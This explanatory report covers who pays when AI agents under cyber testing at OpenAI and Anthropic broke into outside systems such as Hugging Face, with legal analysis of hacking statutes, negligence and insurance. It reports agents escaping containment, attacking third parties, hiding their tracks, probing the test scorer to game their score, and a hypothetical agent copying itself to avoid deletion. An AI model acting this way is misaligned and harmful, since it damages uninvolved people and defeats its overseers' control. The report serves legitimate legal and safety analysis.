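# Liability and insurance for damage that frontier AI testing does to third parties

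## How AI tests have damaged third parties, and the legal terms needed to say who pays

AI developers test their models before release, and some of those tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, broke into real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. Liability law determines whether the victims can make someone else pay for the investigation, the repairs and the lost data, and insurance often determines whether there is money to pay them. Judges, legislators and insurers developed both long before anyone ran tests like these, and much about how they apply is still unsettled.

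In a test, or evaluation, a developer, someone acting for it, or a public body runs an AI model to measure what the model can or will do. The developer is the company that trains the model. A third party is a person or organisation that had no part in the test and did not agree to any of its risks. The models in the 2026 incidents ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools, with little or no human approval. Developers rely on containment, the technical barriers around a test, to keep such agents away from outside systems.

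### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people store and share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. An autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, and Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were the attackers.

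OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the fullest account of the test. The company was running ExploitGym, a standard set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. The two models that took part in the break-in were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

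Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they start counting at different points. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in part in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. It includes the time agents spent on other people's machines before they got into Hugging Face. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, the figure IBTimes UK gives in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

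The best source for the number of agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures are estimates, because METR had to use AI agents that it calls often unreliable for much of the reading, and its data missed a small part of the activity. Hugging Face believed that the agents were after the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Under either explanation, the agents broke in to help with the task OpenAI had set them.

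According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained full control of at least one machine, collected credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live product.

Customers seem to have suffered little harm. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. However, OpenAI reports that agents copied rows from a private dataset into a public one and publicly posted an encrypted copy of a private 16 MB benchmark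 archive.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd behaviour inside OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. The companies connected the two events on 20 July.

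OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity from an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal server and knocked it out. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and found evidence that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. It made fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet a day later.

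Hugging Face's clean-up was ordinary but expensive. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked and replaced credentials, improved its alerting, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which created some work for people the agents may never have affected. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions with an AI model running on its own hardware, because the commercial models it tried first would not process the attack data.

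Hugging Face's disclosure does not include the cost of any of this. METR estimates that its own investigation used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. That gives some idea of what analysis on this scale costs, but it is a poor guide to Hugging Face's costs because METR was studying the agents' reasoning and had nothing to repair.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and a later Anthropic assessment added a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same test contractor (an outside firm that builds or runs tests for a developer), which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration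 gave it access. By Anthropic's account, neither firm knew.

| Date in 2026 | Tester and model | Affected party | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic, with a contractor: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties that Anthropic does not name | Unauthorised access; on a first look, no more severe than the three cases below |
| Between April and July | Anthropic, with Irregular: Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target | The model copied credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
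| Between April and July | Anthropic, with Irregular: Claude Mythos 5 | Owners of 15 systems, among them a security company | A malicious software package ran on all 15; the model took the security company's credentials and entered its database |
| Between April and July | Anthropic, with Irregular: internal research model | One company, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Break-in to an internet-facing application; the model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
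| 8–13 July | OpenAI: internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, some of its users, account holders at other services | Access to production systems, credentials, private code and five customer datasets |
| Came to light after July (alleged) | OpenAI: models not specified | RubyGems (a code repository), the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites | Unauthorised access or attacks, according to the State of California |

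Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact before it had mentioned the deleted records. Deletion can cost more than copying for the owner, who may have to rebuild the lost data.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and biased towards reading the evidence as a sign that the real internet was a simulation. Attributing the damage to the models' recklessness rather than to a badly configured test could shift liability from whoever set up the test, including any contractor, to the company that trained the models.

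The last row of the table rests on allegations that no court has tested. They come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose introduction also mentions attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It is unclear whether the agent behind the health-data case was being tested, because the complaint blames OpenAI's "testing and development activities" together, which could include training runs, where a developer is still shaping the model. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks.

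One episode in California's filing clearly belongs to training rather than testing. On 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its containment and used an outside chatbot, and the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The distinction matters because a contract or insurance policy that covers "testing" might not cover a training run.

Public bodies test models too. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has reported an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts as well. If a government tester causes damage, it might have to pay, even though it neither trained the model nor sells it.

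### Who could pay, and who could claim

The Hugging Face case is a good one for drawing up the full list, because so many organisations had some connection with it.

OpenAI, the developer, is the obvious candidate to pay because it trained the models, chose the test and ran it on its own infrastructure. It also suffered losses when agents took control of parts of its research systems. It had to rebuild a server cluster and hire lawyers and outside investigators, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

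No test contractor took part in OpenAI's test. According to Hugging Face's timeline, ExploitGym's maintainers had no role in running it either. A claimant's lawyer might still look at the maintainers, because METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks made unsolvable by an unintended fault in the benchmark. Irregular was much more directly involved in the Anthropic cases. The models got online from its test environment, or while working with that environment, after what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two firms.

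Suppliers of software and computing power were also involved. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put online, and they worked from there. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. A company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1 hosted an account in which the agents kept credentials and other material. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later put the total at four accounts on outside services. Most of these organisations could both make claims and face them. Modal's customer, for instance, could seek its costs for losing control of the application, but Hugging Face could ask why the application required no login.

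Hugging Face is the main victim, but its own security flaws helped the agents get in, and a defendant would raise that. The other victims are its customers: the owners of the five datasets, the users whose login tokens the agents found on the public internet and used, and everyone who spent time replacing tokens as a precaution.

Any of these organisations may carry insurance, which would make its insurer a possible payer. The insurer can also become a claimant, because an insurer that has paid for a victim's loss can usually pursue whoever caused it. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, The Straits Times reported in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* The suits that followed came from a public interest law group (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face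 hack*) and from California.

### Fault, damages and cover

One household accident illustrates the legal terms. A homeowner hires a tree surgeon to cut down an oak, and a branch falls through the roof of the greenhouse next door.

The neighbour has no contract with the tree surgeon, so any claim she has is in **tort**, a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which a court can award damages. **Damages** are the money that the court orders the wrongdoer to pay, and they usually aim to put the victim back where she would have been without the accident. The neighbour's damages would cover new glass and perhaps the price of her tomatoes.

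**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If a tree surgeon drops a branch on a neighbour's greenhouse, the neighbour has to show that a careful tree surgeon would have roped the branch, that this one did not, and that the greenhouse broke as a result. If the tree surgeon took reasonable care and a freak gust caught the branch, the neighbour bears the loss.

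Under **strict liability**, the defendant pays for the harm however careful he was. American courts reserve this rule for a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals as examples in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* So if the tree surgeon blows up the stump with dynamite and a piece of it lands in the greenhouse, the neighbour does not need to prove that the tree surgeon made a mistake.

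**Vicarious liability** is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, most often an employee acting within the job. If a tree surgeon's assistant carelessly drops a branch and causes damage, the firm pays, even if it chose, trained and supervised him well. It would normally not pay if he smashed a rival's windscreen during his lunch hour. Vicarious liability resembles strict liability in that the employer's own care is no defence, but someone must still have committed a wrong, and that requirement is hard to apply when an AI agent causes the damage.

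The tree surgeon has insurance. His **premium** is the price of the policy, say $2,000 a year. The **limit** is the most that the policy will pay. If the limit is $1 million and a tree does $1.4 million of damage to a house, he owes the remaining $400,000 himself. An **exclusion** is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Many insurers would want one for explosives, and if his policy has one, he has to pay for all the damage from the flying stump himself.

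**Own-loss cover** pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a chainsaw stolen from the van. **Liability cover** pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as the neighbour. The insurance trade calls these first-party and third-party cover. Those terms are confusing here because insurers use "third party" for anyone who claims against the policyholder, including customers.

Own-loss cover is meant for costs like Hugging Face's forensic bill, if Hugging Face has a policy that fits. OpenAI's liability cover would apply only if somebody brought a claim against OpenAI, and liability cover generally pays compensation only where the policyholder is legally bound to pay it. If a court decided that OpenAI had committed no tort and owed nothing on any other ground, even a generous liability policy would pay Hugging Face nothing, and the loss would stay with Hugging Face or its own insurer.

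### Why a test differs from a sale

A business that buys access to an AI model accepts terms that usually state what the developer promises, cap what it owes if things go wrong and say where the parties will settle disputes. The buyer can refuse those terms, bargain over them or insure against the gaps. A third party in a test has no chance to do any of this. The developer cannot hold the third party to a cap it never accepted, but the third party has no promise to rely on either, so it must seek compensation under tort law.

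Hugging Face is a slightly awkward example of a third party, because OpenAI was one of its customers and the two must have had a contract. But that contract covered the use of Hugging Face's platform, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Hugging Face agreed to take on any risk from OpenAI's tests.

A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes also has no contract with the manufacturer, but the car was put on the market, and there is a body of law about defective products. The internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. Injuries of this sort are non-product accidents, meaning harm to people who are not customers, including harm done before any product exists to sell. Weil notes that most existing and proposed AI regulation also starts at external release, which leaves the period before release mostly to the developer's own policies.

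A model under test may also be more dangerous than the one customers get, because the developer has deliberately weakened its safeguards. OpenAI says that its models were "operating under reduced safeguards". A developer that wants to know the most a model can do has to switch off the filters that would block dangerous actions. Anthropic did the same, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the three cases it disclosed in July. The tester therefore depends almost entirely on containment, and when containment fails, third parties are exposed to a version of the model that the developer would not have sold them.

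A customer knows whose product failed, but a third party harmed by an AI test may not learn who was responsible, or even that anything happened. Hugging Face had its own security team and forensic help, yet could not identify its attacker until OpenAI got in touch. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, so whoever suffered that break-in went about seven months without hearing from the only company that could have explained it.

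## Whether an AI agent's break-in counts as its developer's act

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in both the United States and Britain, and American victims can also sue the intruder under the same statutes. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, as Weil points out. It is much less clear that OpenAI is liable when an AI agent does the same thing, because of an argument with three premises:

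1. Computer-crime statutes apply only to a person who gains access knowingly or intentionally.
2. An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot break these statutes itself.
3. Nobody who worked for the developer knew about the break-in or intended it.

If all three are true, then under these statutes nobody committed the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face would instead have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is difficult for other reasons.

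Several American law professors think the argument more or less holds for now. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that courts have never had to deal with intent in anything that is not human, and that he doubts they are ready to. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, especially for computer crimes committed without human intent.

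People who want developers to pay challenge different premises. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, disputes the claim that nobody at the company knew. Weil wants legislators to treat a model's conduct as a person's, so that the model's lack of legal personhood no longer protects the developer. Two US senators want to rewrite the federal hacking statute so that it doesn't require anyone to have intended the break-in. OpenAI has not publicly set out its legal argument, but its account of the incident supports the premise that no employee chose to attack anyone. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company blaming "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

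### What a person must know or intend

The main American and British statutes differ in the state of mind they require.

| Statute | State of mind for the basic access offence | What that would mean at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter systems they had no right to enter |
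| California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502) | The person knowingly and without permission accesses a computer, or causes something else to access it | Someone at OpenAI knew that the agents were getting into outside systems, and caused it |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | The person makes a computer do something, intending to gain access and knowing that the access is unauthorised | Someone at OpenAI meant the agents to get in and knew that Hugging Face had not agreed |

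A defendant can violate the federal Act even if software did the breaking in. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it crashed computers across the early internet. Morris said he had not meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the worm to get into computers he had no right to use, and the Act did not require him to intend the damage.

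OpenAI's position differs from Morris's on that point. The company wanted its agents to break into the practice targets in ExploitGym, which was lawful. A plaintiff would struggle to show that this amounted to an intention to attack Hugging Face.

Proving that OpenAI was reckless would not be enough under the federal Act either. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, and one requires no state of mind about the damage, but all of these require intentional access. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a plaintiff who could prove only that OpenAI had built a poorly contained test would have to use another law.

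California's statute is easier to satisfy. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes it as a ban on "intentionally" accessing computers, but the wording that LASST quotes from it is "knowingly", and a person can know about an intrusion without wanting it. Suppose a manager sees that agents have reached a stranger's server and lets the run continue to meet a deadline. He may regret the intrusion, but he knows about it. He does not need to know that it is illegal, because "knowingly" in California's Penal Code refers to knowledge of the facts. He also need not have accessed the server himself, because the statute covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed.

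English law is the most demanding of the three. A Mondaq commentary, which treats the question as hypothetical because nothing happened in the UK, concludes that the Computer Misuse Act won't apply because the Act refers to a "person", English law has not given AI legal personhood, and many offences require intention. That is right about the agents, but a company is a legal person in England, so it could commit the offence if someone senior enough had the necessary intention and knowledge. On the facts published so far, nobody at OpenAI did. The Act has a separate offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but that also requires the person to know that what he is doing is unauthorised.

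Criminal charges also look unlikely in the United States. In the same AFP report, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway.

### The LASST suit and what OpenAI knew

LASST, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, filed a complaint against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. LASST does not claim that anyone hacked it, so whether it can sue under that law is a separate issue from whether OpenAI broke the hacking law.

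According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing something else to access them, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code). These claims are based on the agents stealing credentials, uploading malicious files and getting into part of the production infrastructure, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. OpenAI has itself published much of this, and the dispute is over whether it acted knowingly.

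According to Lotz, LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused that access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The allegation about the agents requires a court to find that software had a guilty state of mind, which Tokson thinks courts are unlikely to do yet. A court willing to consider it would have some evidence, because the agents tried to hide what they had done. When a human burglar does this, juries tend to take it as a sign that he knew he should not have been in the house.

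The allegation about employees is more conventional but harder to support with the evidence now public. OpenAI says it connected its tests with the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If so, nobody there knew during the attack that agents were inside Hugging Face. Internal messages could show otherwise, and LASST could demand them if the case reaches discovery.

That leaves wilful blindness, the legal term for deliberately avoiding learning a fact in order to deny knowing it. For example, a courier might suspect that his parcel contains drugs and take care not to look inside. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The court added that neither recklessness nor negligence is enough. A California court applying a California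 statute might use a different test, but this one gives an idea of how much LASST may have to prove.

LASST relies on several things OpenAI did, including, according to Lotz, its decisions to disable cyber guardrails and to set the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* also reports the allegation that OpenAI did not supervise the agents carefully after switching off its cyber safety classifiers, the filters that restrict harmful hacking. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) summarises the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

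Most of this is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge. Switching off the classifiers shows that OpenAI knew its agents would attempt attacks, but it expected the attempts to stay inside the test. According to METR, the unsolvable tasks came from an unintended fault in the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's state of mind unless someone there knew of the fault. Failing to watch a test is wilful blindness only if the developer did so to avoid finding something out.

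The most useful facts for LASST may be the early warnings from the flagged run in June and the compromised server in early July, after which OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. But that server belonged to OpenAI, so LASST would need more evidence to show that staff suspected agents of entering other people's machines. The California Attorney General alleges such evidence in a separate suit, claiming that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing third parties' resources. The case for knowledge or wilful blindness would be quite strong if OpenAI's staff noticed the signs and ignored them, but missing them would be negligence at most.

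According to the California Political Review, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that the theory is not limited to Hugging Face or OpenAI. The theory seems to fit the Anthropic incidents less well. Anthropic says neither it nor its test contractor knew the models had internet access, and there is no public record of an early warning that either firm ignored. Someone who believes a machine is offline cannot easily know that it is entering a stranger's database. A developer that continued a test after an alarm about outside traffic would be in a much worse position.

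OpenAI's spokesman called what happened at Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit". According to the National Law Review, the company has also pointed to its technical report, the slower pace of its development and the model it has held back from release. None of that addresses the elements of section 502. News outlets have reported no hearing or ruling since the suit was filed.

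Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a broader suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four organisations filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its introduction describes agents "acting without human control" in attacks on a university library and an Australian government health database. That wording helps to show that the technology is dangerous, but it could hurt a plaintiff who also has to prove that a human knew what was happening.

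### The defence that AB 316 removes

If OpenAI argues that its agents did the hacking and the company did not, LASST is ready to cite Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Under this law, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The words "modified" and "used" would probably extend the rule beyond the company that trained the model to a test contractor that ran it.

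Suppose an agent under test deletes a small company's customer records, and the company sues the developer for negligence in California. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that no human is responsible because the agent itself decided to delete the records. The company must still prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deletion, and that the company suffered a loss. The developer can still argue that the test was careful, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the company was partly to blame because it kept no backups.

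AB 316 removes one defense, but the plaintiff must still prove the case in the usual way. The law does not impose strict liability or treat an agent's act as its developer's.

AB 316 may do even less for a plaintiff who has to prove knowledge. A defence is a reason the defendant should not be liable even though the plaintiff has proved her case. If OpenAI says that nobody there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, it is denying part of LASST's case, and it doesn't need to argue that the AI acted autonomously. LASST would presumably reply that this is the forbidden defence in different words. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI, and that developers cannot avoid the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" The reading that favours OpenAI is probably better, because AB 316 restricts what a defendant may argue but does not remove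 the word "knowingly" from section 502.

The section also requires harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face could easily meet that requirement. A defendant would probably dispute whether LASST meets it, because LASST's harm consists of staff time spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public.

### California's case against the test itself

A plaintiff can also avoid this question by suing over what the humans did. California Attorney General Rob Bonta did this when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

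Under this theory, the relevant knowledge is of the danger, and OpenAI has said publicly that it ran the models with reduced safeguards. The state therefore has less need to show that anyone knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the nuisance claim depends on whether the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state also claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other people's systems without authorisation, which could again raise the question of whether the break-in counts as OpenAI's act.

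OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a weak defence to a claim that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major lab has seen the problem, it is easier to argue that a developer should expect it. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

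### Employees, agents and the bouncer

Vicarious liability for employees, also called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), would suit a victim like Hugging Face well, because the victim would not have to prove what anyone else at OpenAI knew.

Weil argues that, for now, a developer cannot be held liable for an AI system's acts as an employer is for an employee's, because the system is not an employee and has no duties under tort law, so it cannot commit a tort. He adds that the federal hacking statute, which requires intent, was written for humans. He does not discuss California's statute, under which LASST is trying to avoid the problem by proving what OpenAI's human employees knew.

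Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face attack if the law treated AI systems as having tort duties. He compares the agents to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival, because he is then pursuing his own business instead of the club's.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* stresses that nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face and that its task was to maximise its ExploitGym score. For vicarious liability, the assigned task matters more than the lack of an instruction to attack. The agents look like a bouncer who breaks someone's arm while working the door, whose employer can be liable even though nobody told him to do it. It makes no difference whether the agents broke in to get the answers, as Hugging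 Face thought, or to understand the scorer, as METR concluded, since either would have helped with the assigned task.

OpenAI could object that its model specification, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids such conduct. An employer's similar argument failed in the 1862 English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*. A bus driver had blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although the company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay because the driver was doing his job, even though he did it badly and against orders.

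Suppose instead that an agent in the same test stops working on the benchmark and breaks into Hugging Face to store a copy of its own model files there, so that nobody can delete them. The damage and the clean-up bill might be the same, but this agent looks like the bouncer who goes after his rival. Weil says that a developer would probably not be responsible for misconduct in pursuit of a goal that the model picked up in training and the developer never intended.

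The bouncer analogy is weaker when an agent pursues a goal of its own. A nightclub has nothing to do with its bouncer's love life, but the developer's training produced the agent's unwanted goal, even if by accident. A bouncer also has a life outside work, whereas an agent in a test acts entirely through software and computing power that someone has given it. The result would also be odd policy. A developer would pay if its model cheated too eagerly at an assigned task, but might avoid paying by arguing in court that the model had an agenda of its own, which most people would find more alarming.

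Judges would also need to determine what the agent was trying to do, which can be difficult. The November complaint against the five developers mentions an agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If someone had asked the agent to look into a crime, the report was poor work within its job, but if the agent's task was unrelated, the report looks more like the bouncer's private quarrel. Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the motive for the July attack even with extensive records, and the developer usually holds such records.

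### Bills that would make the developer answer

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the agent's goal irrelevant. Weil says they share the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The user, and any intermediary that fine-tuned the model or built the software around it, would be liable if they intended the conduct or were negligent about it. If none of them were at fault, the developer would be liable, however careful it was.

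Under that rule, OpenAI would be liable for the July attack whether its agents broke into Hugging Face to get a high score or to find a hiding place, since a human who did so for either reason would have committed a tort. The Anthropic incidents are more complicated because, at least on Weil's summary of the principle, the test contractor might be liable if its negligence caused the misconfiguration.

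Anthropic also concluded that its models had tended to interpret the real internet as a simulation, so a court would have to ask how the law treats a human who makes that mistake. For some torts the mistake makes no difference. For example, a person who takes someone else's umbrella, sincerely believing it is his own, is still liable. If a tort requires knowledge that permission was lacking, the court would again have to decide what was known, this time by a hypothetical human.

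Neither bill was law when Weil wrote about them in July 2026. He described them as introduced and was still urging state legislatures and Congress to adopt the principle.

The federal proposal would still require fault, but the fault would lie in running an agent or failing to safeguard it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November.

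The descriptions don't make clear what an operator would have to know. MeriTalk's wording suggests that knowingly running the agent is enough, while 葉 reports that the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Under 葉's version, an operator could still plead ignorance, much as OpenAI can now.

Developers would find it harder to plead ignorance. A company that runs ExploitGym is measuring how well its model can hack, so it could hardly deny having reason to know that the model might be capable of hacking. Congress cannot make the July attack a crime retroactively, but if a similar attack happened under the new law, the dispute would be over whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

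## When running a test is negligent

A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove that anyone at the developer knew about the break-in. She has to prove five things, which lawyers call the elements of negligence:

1. The developer owed her a duty to take care.
2. It breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care.
3. The breach was a factual cause of her loss.
4. A loss of that kind was foreseeable.
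5. She suffered actual damage.

AB 316 still leaves the plaintiff to prove all five elements of negligence. Hugging Face would have the most trouble proving breach, because nobody has settled what a careful developer does when it tests a hacking model with reduced safeguards. Tokson called the law here "all a bit unwritten" in an AFP report that The Straits Times published, since no AI agent had broken out and hacked strangers before.

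### Duty to strangers

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, even if they have never dealt with the victim. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's supreme court listed factors for deciding when to do so, including how foreseeable the harm was, how heavily a duty would burden the defendant, and the availability and cost of insurance. A company that launches thousands of hacking agents would have trouble arguing for an exemption, though courts are more cautious about imposing a duty to prevent purely financial losses.

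The law rarely makes one person protect strangers from another's wrongdoing, so the developer might argue that it had no duty to prevent damage done by the agents. But that argument treats the agents as people, which would contradict the developer's position if its defence to a hacking claim is that an agent is not a person. If the agent is just software, then the developer let its own dangerous equipment escape.

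English law can impose a duty to guard against damage by escapees, even when they are human. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a youth detention centre, were on an island in Poole Harbour with three officers, who allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. The boys took one yacht and ran it into another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty, because the officers had control of the boys and a yacht was the obvious way off the island. A developer has more control over its agents than the officers had over the boys, and the obvious way for an agent to escape is onto someone else's computer.

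### The Hand formula

A court decides whether a defendant breached its duty by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's place. The best-known method for this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man employed to look after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours.

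Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice a precaution's cost is compared with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a hacking test has a 10% chance of letting agents escape and cause outsiders $20 million in damage. Monitoring would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 2%. The expected loss would fall from $2 million to $0.4 million, so spending $1 million would prevent $1.6 million of expected loss. A developer that doesn't monitor the test is therefore negligent, and if agents escape as a result, it owes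 the full $20 million.

If the developer pays for the monitoring and agents escape anyway, the developer has taken reasonable care, so under negligence law the victims bear the $20 million loss. Averaged over many monitored tests, their loss is $0.4 million per test.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities, as these invented figures show:

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a $20 million escape | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to leave it out? |
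|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 million | Falls from 10% to 2% | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Monitoring, if escapes are ten times rarer | $1 million | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | $160,000 | No |
| A separate network, added to the monitoring in the first row | $500,000 | Falls from 2% to 1% | $200,000 | No |

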